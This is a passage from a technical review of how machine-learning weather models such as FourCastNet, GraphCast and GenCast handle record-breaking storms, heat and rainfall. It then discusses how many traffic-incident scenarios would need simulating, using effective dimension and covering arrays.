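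The clearest example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in one day. The models trained on the full and random datasets forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and in nearly all of their 255 forecasts the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

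The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the models predicted that it would weaken towards intensities in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable. The random training set gave nearly the same results as the full one, so the smaller quantity of data does not explain the failure.

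FourCastNet returned towards familiar values, whereas ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond their data. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) reports a similar result from a comparison of data-driven models with a physics-based one on a 2017 storm over California, moved into a warmer future climate. Within 24 hours, two models of the same Fourier type as FourCastNet had lost almost all of the difference that the warmer climate made. For a warning service, returning to familiar values is the worse error because it makes an unprecedented storm look manageable.

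The models trained without strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better in that ocean than the model trained without strong cyclones anywhere. They forecast strengthening for all of the test storms there, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. The model trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched the full model on three of 13 Western Pacific storms. Removing strong Pacific cyclones eliminated about half as many training samples as removing strong cyclones everywhere, and removing the Atlantic ones eliminated only about 9% as many. Both models still did worse than the full model, possibly because they had fewer intense storms to train on. Some transfer between oceans was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly encode location and a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

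### Why strong mid-latitude storms did not help

Every model's training data included pressures below 988 hPa. Even the training set without strong tropical cyclones had many, in winter storms between about 40 and 60 degrees north. If a model needed only examples of low pressure, these storms should have provided them.

But the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its winds peak close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds follow a different pattern. In the tropics, winds rise markedly as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the mid-latitudes the connection is much looser, and low pressure often occurs with light winds. The combination of very low pressure with the winds and warmth of a tropical cyclone was therefore new, although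 the pressure alone was not. The motorway model has the same difficulty when slow traffic on one stretch coincides with fast traffic just downstream.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from ignorance of a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces in a tropical cyclone nearly balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push from the curved path and the rotation. ERA5 storms satisfied this balance, but the full model's forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. Forecasts from the model trained without strong cyclones were not noticeably worse. Since the full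 model could forecast Category 5 storms without satisfying this balance, the lack of examples is a more likely cause of the other model's failure. Adding the balance to the training objective might therefore not be enough to fix that failure.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other data-driven weather models, because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test any. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which presents a generative model of rainstorms, treats the general question as open. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, citing results from models that forecast probabilities. The cyclone result is strong evidence that training on weaker storms is not always enough, but it does not show that extrapolation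 is impossible for every model and type of weather.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain, and 259.5 mm at the wettest station in the country. ERA5, which averages rain over larger areas, shows a 12-hour peak of 60 mm in a box 100 km wide around the city. The highest value for the same box in the models' training data was 33 mm.

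*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how three data-driven models forecast the storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System both predicted more than 50 mm of rain. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm. FuXi, a model from Fudan University, predicted the timing and location correctly but only about 25 mm of rain. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

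Two of the models had therefore gone far beyond the local record, but this did not require the extrapolation that FourCastNet could not do, because the storm was new only to Dubai. It was a mid-latitude cyclone that had reached unusually far south, and the training data held many such cyclones elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Around Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier storm there. Similar combinations were common in other regions. The researchers call learning from such distant events "translocation".

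Researchers tested whether GraphCast had forecast unusually heavy rain in Dubai by learning from similar storms elsewhere. They capped the rainfall from those storms in the training data at 30 mm per 12 hours, close to Dubai's own historical maximum, left the Dubai data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for the Dubai storm fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly.

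If GraphCast had relied only on weaker storms near Dubai, its forecast should not have changed, so the result supports the idea that it learned from storms elsewhere. This evidence is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment because capping the rain leaves the strong storms in the training data but falsely shows them bringing moderate rain. Because GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, training on these false examples could also have suppressed an ability to extrapolate. Training from scratch without the storms would avoid the problem, but the team judged it too expensive for a model of this size.

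A forecast can be inaccurate even when the training data includes stronger events. For the five wettest cyclones of this type in 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. If a model predicts intense rain slightly in the wrong place, squared error penalises it both where the rain was forecast and where it fell, so training favours weaker, more spread-out rain. FuXi's forecast for Dubai reached 44 mm one day ahead, but only about 25 mm five days ahead. Both forecasts were for the same storm, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

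The cyclone and Dubai results both suggest that transfer requires training events of at least comparable strength, possibly from another place, in which the variables are related in the same way. When the training data contain no event that strong, the model has to extrapolate, and FourCastNet managed only a few hectopascals beyond its limit. The results weaken the argument that incidents vary too much to simulate in advance, since a simulated incident doesn't have to match a real one in every parameter to be useful. But they also suggest that simulating single blocked lanes may not prepare a traffic model for the closure of a whole road, where the queue behaves differently.

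### Why average scores give no warning

By the usual measures, the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones were as good as the others, with similar errors over the globe, over the tropics and for Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well, because a storm's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. Likewise, the training that spoiled GraphCast's Dubai forecast hardly changed its global scores in 72 test cases.

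Like traffic incidents, Category 5 storms are too small a share of the test data to change an average much. There is a more basic problem when the test cases come from the same kind of record as the training data. In the traffic example, the straight-line model would score perfectly on new measurements of light traffic in both worlds, so we couldn't tell from the score which world the model is in.

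Agreement within an ensemble does not show that a forecast is right, either. All 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee from the models trained without strong cyclones began with the same mistake. The ensemble varied the starting conditions and the models' random starting weights, but the same storms were missing from every model's training data, so the spread of the forecasts left out the largest source of uncertainty.

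A model that had learned the laws of the atmosphere might still be reliable in a record storm, because the same laws hold there. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that high average skill shows a model has learned them. They trained a model to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. It still had useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for a similar model that ran forwards. They also tested Pangu-Weather, another data-driven model, comparing a version that advances in 24-hour steps with one that advances in one-hour steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0, even though small errors grew more realistically in the one-hour version, closer to how they grow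 in physics-based models.

A direct test is to withhold a severe class of events from training and see how the model forecasts those events. Sun and colleagues could do this for Category 5 cyclones because the record contains them. For an event that has never happened, the withheld cases would have to come from a simulator.

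## Whether current weather models fail on record-breaking events

Testing a weather model on records set after its training data ended takes less compute than retraining it without its most extreme events. Two 2026 studies ran this test and reached opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts and found that a physics-based model forecast records better than AI models did. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles and found that the AI models did better. Much of the dispute is about whether single forecasts are a fair test.

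### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records at midnight and noon UTC. About one in 1,100 of the temperatures tested was a heat record. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

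The physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The data-driven models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which also produce one forecast each. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three data-driven models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest root mean square error for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

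The data-driven forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES had nearly constant errors for cold records and only mildly underestimated heat and wind records. The data-driven models also forecast too few records, and their errors tended to occur on the same ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

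### Why a forecast of the mean is too mild

Single-forecast models such as GraphCast usually learn by minimizing squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes given today's weather, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 36°C with a probability of 80% or 41°C with a probability of 20%, and the local record is 40°C. The conditional mean is 37°C. Its expected squared error is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4, while a forecast of 41°C would have an expected squared error of 0.8 × 5² = 20. A perfectly trained model would therefore always forecast 37°C in these conditions, even though the temperature would break the record in 20% of cases.

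HRES does not average over outcomes. It calculates one way in which the weather could develop, and that can include a record. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing it with a conditional mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality. To see how far this argument goes, compare the conditional mean over 100 such days with a physics-based run that produces 36°C or 41°C at random, with the correct probabilities:

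| | Conditional mean | One random run |
|---|---|---|
| Records forecast (20 occur) | 0 | 20 |
| Mean squared error, all days | 4 | 8 |
| Average error on record days | 4°C too low | 4°C too low |
| Mean squared error on record days | 16 | 20 |

The difference between a conditional mean and a random run can explain why data-driven models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. On those days, a random run is just as biased as the conditional mean and has a larger squared error. HRES may have had better information about the record days or a tendency towards extremes. Or the data-driven models may have forecast even less extreme values than the true conditional mean, which would be the extrapolation failure that Zhang and colleagues suspect.

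Wessel and colleagues' own results suggest that HRES differs systematically from a random run of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. When a heat record occurred in 2022, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in over 80% of cases, while a random run would be warmer only about half the time. One likely reason is that HRES had a 9 km grid and the ensemble an 18 km grid, and the reference data came from the 9 km model.

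### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. The outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecast equals the predictable part, and an "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecast has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecast has an error of 2.12 and the extremist 1.61.

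The same simulation weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments. When the outcome is y, the perfect forecast is y/3 on average, so even its average shortfall, two thirds of y, grows in proportion to the size of the event. Errors that grow with the margin of a record are therefore not evidence of a cap by themselves. The comparison with HRES is better evidence, because HRES predicted the same unpredictable weather and its errors grew much less.

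Zhang and colleagues recognized the dilemma and checked their result in two ways. They first counted false alarms as well as missed records. A forecast's precision is the share of its predicted records that occurred, and its recall is the share of actual records that it predicted. Raising all of a model's forecasts improves recall but usually lowers precision. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down by up to 1.5 standard deviations and plotted precision against recall. HRES had higher precision than the data-driven models at the same recall for all three types of record. If the data-driven forecasts had only been uniformly too mild, the shifts would have corrected them.

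But forecasts that are conditional means are too mild by different amounts on different days, so a uniform shift cannot correct them. Wessel and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that converted single forecasts into probabilities as well as the data allowed. In those studies, the data-driven forecasts contained more information about extremes than the physics-based ones.

For the second check, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. They kept only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES again had the smaller error. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, because a perfect forecast is unbiased for every value it takes. But this guarantee doesn't cover a selection that also depends on another model's forecast. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent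 scoring functions* (2021) warns that the dilemma can return when evaluators keep only events that were forecast as extreme, or both forecast and observed as extreme. The check also leaves out every record that either model failed to forecast.

### Ensembles and the heat of 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested an "older generation" of models, according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who did not take part in the study (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer models produce ensembles of forecasts, but Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data.

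Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two of the newer models from Google DeepMind. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) explains that the research version of WeatherNext 2 makes two forecasts for each training case. Its score is the average error of the two forecasts minus half the difference between them, and lower is better. In the example with 36°C and 41°C, two forecasts of 37°C have an expected score of 1.6, and two forecasts of 36°C have 1.0. Two independent forecasts that each have a 20% chance of being 41°C and are otherwise 36°C have an expected score of 0.8, the lowest possible. Training therefore rewards the model for including the record in the right share of its forecasts.

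Wessel and colleagues compared the two models with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also used records from 1979 to 2017, but set a separate record for each time of day so that unusually warm nights could count. The researchers also tested a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, because weather services usually correct such an ensemble before using it. For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread, then drew 51 new members from a bell curve.

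The predicted probability of a record was scored in every case, whether or not a record occurred, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Forecasting the true probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, average score, and exaggeration is heavily penalized. If records occur on 20% of days, always forecasting 20% gives an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always forecasting 0% and 0.80 for always forecasting 100%.

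The results for heat records were:

| | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records that occurred per 100 forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 148 | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics-based ensemble | 14% | 72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 94–96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 97 | 9–17% |

The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the third covers all lead times. The second column measures reliability, and the two data-driven models come close to the ideal of 100. The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records because its members were too similar, and the observed temperature was often higher than any of them predicted. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 members predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

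The last column should carry less weight than the other two because it covers only days on which records occurred. The corrected ensemble looks as good as WeatherNext 2 there partly because it forecast far too many records. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members, which gave it more chances to include a record than the physics-based ensemble had with 50. Neither problem affects the Brier scores, which Wessel and colleagues adjusted for ensemble size.

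The advantage varied by region. For record-breaking events, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by over 30% in Asia, but GenCast improved it by only 1–2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes. One year contains few independent heatwaves in any region, so the regional figures could differ considerably in another year.

Running a single-forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions produces an ensemble with less computation. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, using four ways of varying the starting conditions. Their ensembles came closer to ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven ensembles but did not match them. The choice of model mattered more than how the starting conditions were varied. These results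 fit the conditional-mean explanation, because each ensemble member still comes from a model that learned to average over outcomes.

### How the reference data affect the ranking

In their main comparisons, both studies scored forecasts against gridded reconstructions of the weather instead of thermometer readings. One reconstruction, ERA5, has a coarser grid and comes from an older model than the other, ECMWF's operational analysis, which provides the starting state for HRES. A record in one is often not a record in the other. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

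In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the records from ERA5, then measured the data-driven models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the operational analysis. This convention probably favoured HRES. Choosing the highest values in ERA5 tends to pick out cases where ERA5 is slightly too warm, which makes forecasts scored against it look too cool. The operational analysis was indeed slightly less extreme in those cases. On the other hand, the data-driven models started from ERA5 states that included observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

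Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis both to identify records and to score every model. HRES again outperformed both. This comparison is fairer, although the operational analysis comes from the same model as HRES.

Wessel and colleagues' result depends just as much on the choice of reference. They first scored the forecasts against the operational analysis, on which both data-driven models had trained. When they scored the same forecasts against ERA5, much of the data-driven models' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The data-driven models had learned fine local temperature patterns, especially in mountains, that appear in the operational analysis but not in ERA5.

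The data-driven models still forecast records better than the physics-based ensemble when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. Three days ahead, their advantage was less than half as large as in the main comparison. About half of the station records were above every member of the data-driven ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble, so a warning service that relied on the highest member of any of these ensembles would often have underestimated the record.

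### Which years the models had trained on

Both studies define a record by comparison with 1979–2017, but several of the models had trained on later years:

| Forecasts | Test year | Training after 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 2018 and 2020 | None |
| FuXi | 2020 | None |
| GraphCast | 2018 | None |
| GraphCast | 2020 | 2018–2019 |
| GraphCast, operational | 2020 | 2018–2021 |
| GenCast, operational | 2022 | 2018–2021 |
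| WeatherNext 2 | 2022 | 2018–2021, possibly 2022 |

A temperature in 2022 could break a place's record from 1979–2017 and still be lower than one from 2019 in GenCast's training data for that place. Some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' test were therefore within the range of the models' local training data.

WeatherNext 2 may have been trained on data from 2022, the year used to test it. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to check the model during development, then trained the final version on data up to and including that year. Google says the archived forecasts came from an operational version, but does not give a training cut-off for the 2022 forecasts. GenCast does not have this problem, because Google DeepMind produced each year's archived forecasts with a version trained only on earlier years. GenCast's 21% improvement is therefore more reliable evidence for data-driven models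 than WeatherNext 2's 24%.

Zhang and colleagues tested operational GraphCast on record-breaking events from 2020, a year included in its training data, and HRES still beat it, so missing examples are unlikely to fully explain its errors. Simulated heatwaves could help a model that lacks examples of extreme heat, but a model trained on squared error would still forecast the mean when the outcome is uncertain, however many simulated heatwaves it learned from.

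Pangu-Weather and FuXi were not trained on any later years, so missing examples could explain more of their errors. The study does not separate this effect from that of averaging over outcomes.

### Whether a local record is new to a global model

Zhang and colleagues call their records out-of-distribution because at least one variable is outside its training range for that place and month. That definition would suit a separate model for each grid cell, but GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, so it can learn about a temperature that is new to one cell from places where that temperature is common. A January record may also be an ordinary April temperature in the same cell.

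Many local heat records probably resemble the Dubai rainfall, which had precedents elsewhere, more than they resemble the cyclones missing from FourCastNet's training data. A hot, dry air mass can break a record in one region and still behave like many earlier air masses in other regions.

Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, but they show that any such limits did not make the data-driven forecasts of record heat in 2022 worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. To test extrapolation, researchers would have to separate records with close precedents elsewhere in the training data from those without. If the data-driven models lost their advantage only on the second group, that would be much clearer evidence of a limit to extrapolation.

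### Cold, rain and tropical cyclones

Temperature is an easy variable for such tests because it changes smoothly over space and time. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind records, so Zhang and colleagues' single-forecast results for those records still stand. There is no matching comparison of ensembles. Neither study covers rain. In Almeida and colleagues' tests, the models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rainfall.

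*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared data-driven ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. It tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, and WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on 53 storms from 2025. By 2025 the physics-based ensemble had a 9 km grid, which made it a stronger baseline than in the 2022 heat study.

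The data-driven models were better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting where the storms would go. For each storm, the researchers turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability at the storm's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better for about 90% of the storms scored, and GenCast for 78%. In the earlier group, GenCast did better for 68% and FourCastNet 3 for 58%. The scores exclude storms that too few members of any one ensemble reproduced, including 12 of the 53 in 2025.

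For the 2025 storms, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak, except at long lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues took the peak wind from each ensemble member before averaging, so averaging over possible outcomes cannot explain the weak winds. The two data-driven ensembles also had too little spread, so actual winds fell outside their range too often.

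One possible cause is the training data. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. Both models were trained on ERA5 and then on the operational analysis, but their storm intensities remained closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause. If ERA5 is the cause, the models failed because the data understated the strength of strong storms, not because it lacked them, and more examples with the same error would not help.

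The cyclone results are about rare events more than unprecedented ones, because a storm needed only hurricane-strength winds to qualify and the training data contain many such storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms known to have formed, so the test could not measure false alarms about storms that never developed.

The models' underestimation of cyclone winds may be temporary. Alet and colleagues report that an experimental extension of their model, trained to predict cyclones directly, forecast intensity substantially better than the standard version. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that a cyclone model's forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure had state-of-the-art accuracy. Google has since introduced WeatherNext 3, which has a grid spacing of about 5 to 10 km instead of 25 km and is newer than any model in these comparisons.

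## How the number of scenarios grows, and when they need not all be simulated

Peled and colleagues reject offline simulation as impractical because incidents differ in too many parameters, including location, road layout, weather, how full the lanes are, the vehicles involved and the distance to traffic controls. They believe a model trained on the few combinations engineers can simulate in advance must underperform on some of the others.

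We can calculate whether there are too many combinations to simulate. If there are, whether the model must perform badly depends on how traffic responds to the parameters.

### Counting the scenarios

If each of d parameters has k possible values, or levels, there are kᵈ scenarios. Peled and colleagues' simulator took at most 45 seconds to run 15 minutes of traffic on an 11 km stretch of motorway. At that speed, running every scenario once on one machine would take:

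| Parameters | Levels of each | Scenarios | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 8 hours |
| 8 | 5 | 390,625 | 203 days |
| 8 | 10 | 100 million | 143 years |
| 15 | 5 | 30.5 billion | 43,500 years |

A thousand machines would finish the 390,625 runs in about five hours, but would need more than 43 years to run every combination of 15 parameters with five levels each.

Running each scenario once may not be enough, because simulated traffic varies at random from run to run. Ten runs of each would take 5.6 years instead of 203 days, though fewer may be enough for a model trained on all the runs, because it also averages over similar scenarios. Many parameters are also continuous, so testing only a few levels leaves gaps. For a blockage of 10 to 90 minutes, five levels are 20 minutes apart. Doubling the number of levels for all eight parameters would multiply the number of runs by 2⁸, or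 256.

Sequences of events add more scenarios. In their experiments, Peled and colleagues defined 81 scenarios by combining three levels of demand, three positions along the road and nine ways of placing one or two obstacles in the lanes. One run of each takes about an hour, so these incidents could easily have been simulated in advance. If a second incident follows the first while demand stays the same, there are 3 × 27 × 27 = 2,187 scenarios. A third incident raises the number to 59,049, even if the timing is fixed.

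However, kᵈ includes combinations that never occur. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorts 1,533 recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 252 possible combinations of 14 activities, six angles of tilt and three levels of intensity. Only 78 of the combinations appeared, although some of the missing ones may just be rare. Excluding impossible combinations would not help enough for incidents with 15 parameters. If only one combination in a thousand were possible, simulating all the possible ones would still take 43 machine-years.

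Online simulation reduces the number of scenarios by fixing the parameters that are already known. If a distress signal and the road sensors supply five of the eight parameters, 125 scenarios remain, which take 94 minutes on one machine or 45 seconds on 125 machines. Each unknown parameter still multiplies the number of scenarios, so online simulation avoids the combinatorial problem only to the extent that the incident can be observed.

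### Predicting the scenarios between the runs

A scenario need not be simulated if a model can predict its outcome from similar ones. Suppose that each parameter and the outcome, such as a delay, range from 0 to 1, and that the outcomes of two scenarios never differ by more than the distance between their parameters (a Lipschitz condition). Each run then predicts the outcome of every scenario within a distance e of it with an error of at most e.

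To guarantee this everywhere, each parameter needs 1/(2e) evenly spaced levels, so d parameters need (1/(2e))ᵈ runs. For an error of 0.1, or 6 minutes if the longest delay is an hour, each parameter needs five levels, and eight parameters need all 390,625 runs. This kind of smoothness lets us predict the scenarios between the runs, but it does not make the grid smaller.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026) state the same limit as an error rate in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of what can be learned about a function from a limited number of its values. With n runs, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many runs. If the outcome also has s well-behaved derivatives, the rate improves to n^(−s/d). With eight parameters (d = 8) and s = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many runs instead of 256.

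The number of runs needed still grows exponentially even if the functions are infinitely smooth. Krieg and Ullrich describe a proof for such functions when no derivative is larger than 1. With fewer than 2^(d/2) runs (rounding d/2 down), there is always a function of this kind that equals zero in every run but reaches 1 elsewhere. Its negative also equals zero in every run but reaches −1. No method can tell the two apart using only these runs, just as no method could distinguish the two traffic worlds from records of light traffic.

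This minimum is about a billion runs for 60 parameters, but only 16 for eight and 128 for 15, so the theorem does not show that a road incident has too many parameters to simulate. The theorem also concerns the worst-case error on the hardest function. For some classes of functions, a randomly chosen set of runs can keep the expected average error small without the number of runs growing exponentially with the number of parameters.

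Delay does not always change smoothly with demand, however. If a blocked lane leaves room for 2,000 vehicles an hour, no lasting queue forms at a demand of 1,900, but at 2,200 the queue grows by 200 vehicles every hour. The rate at which delay rises with demand therefore changes abruptly at 2,000, and it may change again when the queue reaches the previous junction. Other parameters, such as which lane is blocked, have no values in between.

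### When only a few parameters act together

The number of runs falls much further if the effects of the parameters mostly add up. Suppose rain adds four minutes to the delay wherever the incident happens, and every other parameter works in the same way. With eight parameters at five levels, a model then has only 33 numbers to learn: an average, plus four adjustments for each parameter. If pairs of parameters can interact, it has to learn another 16 numbers for each of the 28 pairs. The table gives the minimum number of runs needed to determine all of these numbers:

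| Parameters that can interact | 8 parameters | 15 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 61 |
| Any two | 481 | 1,741 |
| Any three | 4,065 | 30,861 |
| All | 390,625 | 30.5 billion |

At 45 seconds a run, 30,861 runs take one machine 16 days. Random variation between runs would mean more runs are needed, but 16 days is only about a millionth of 43,500 years. Scenarios that are too many to enumerate are therefore too many to cover only if many parameters interact at once, which Peled and colleagues do not establish.

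The usual measure of how many parameters act together is the effective dimension. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, explains two versions of it. Both begin by splitting the variance of the outcome into the parts due to single parameters, to pairs, to triples and so on:

total variance = Σ (single parameters) + Σ (pairs) + Σ (triples) + …

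In the superposition sense, the effective dimension is the smallest s for which interactions of at most s parameters account for 99% of the variance. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest s for which the first s parameters and all their interactions account for 99% of the variance.

Owen describes a model of mortgage payments with 360 inputs, one interest rate for each month over 30 years. Additive effects of individual inputs accounted for about 99.96% of the variance in one outcome, so its effective dimension was 1 in the superposition sense. Most of the inputs could still matter, however. In an earlier study of ten such outcomes, using a slightly different truncation measure, the effective dimension ranged from 42 to 338.

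*High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) notes that many functions in practice depend strongly on only a few inputs or on interactions between small numbers of them. Krieg and Ullrich also list structures that keep the number of runs manageable, such as sums of functions of a few parameters each, or parameters whose importance falls off quickly. None of these results is about road incidents, so engineers would have to measure the effective dimension of incident delays.

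The effective dimension can also be low even when one combination of parameters is dangerous, because it is based on variance, which averages over all scenarios. Suppose additive effects give the delay a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and one combination of three parameters adds another 10 minutes. If each parameter has five levels, that combination occurs in one scenario in 125. It adds less than 1% to the variance, so the effective dimension is still 1, but the best additive model underestimates the delay in that combination by about 9 minutes.

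Engineers use sensitivity screening to look for parameters they can leave out. The simplest version starts from a standard scenario and changes one parameter at a time. With 15 parameters at two levels each, this takes 16 runs. If four of them turn out to matter, a full grid of those four at five levels needs only 625 runs. But changing one parameter at a time misses those that matter only in combination, such as a hard shoulder that may make no difference until the lane beside it is blocked.

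Which settings appear important also depends on the outcome used to judge them. To calibrate their simulator, Peled and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to select the nine settings, mostly for driver behaviour, that most affected how well the simulation matched speeds, flows and travel times measured on weekday mornings. A setting that has little effect on an ordinary morning, such as how drivers merge around an obstacle, could still be important in an incident.

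### Choosing a limited number of runs

A regular grid wastes runs when only some parameters matter. With eight parameters, a grid with just five values of each takes 390,625 runs, and if four of the parameters have no effect, each combination of the other four is run 625 times. A space-filling design spreads the runs more evenly. One common type, the Latin hypercube, divides the range of each parameter into as many slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice, so 500 runs cover 500 different values of every parameter.

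With eight parameters, any set of 500 runs leaves some scenario that differs from every run in at least one parameter by at least 23% of that parameter's range. If only three parameters matter and engineers know which, a 7 × 7 × 7 grid of 343 runs reduces this gap to about 7%. Space-filling designs are therefore most useful when few parameters matter.

Covering arrays are designed for combinations of distinct levels. A t-way covering array is a list of runs in which every combination of levels of any t parameters appears at least once. For example, these nine runs form a two-way array for four parameters with three levels each:

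| Run | Position | Blocked lane | Demand | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Left | Low | Dry |
| 2 | Start | Middle | Medium | Rain |
| 3 | Start | Right | High | Fog |
| 4 | Centre | Left | Medium | Fog |
| 5 | Centre | Middle | High | Dry |
| 6 | Centre | Right | Low | Rain |
| 7 | End | Left | High | Rain |
| 8 | End | Middle | Low | Fog |
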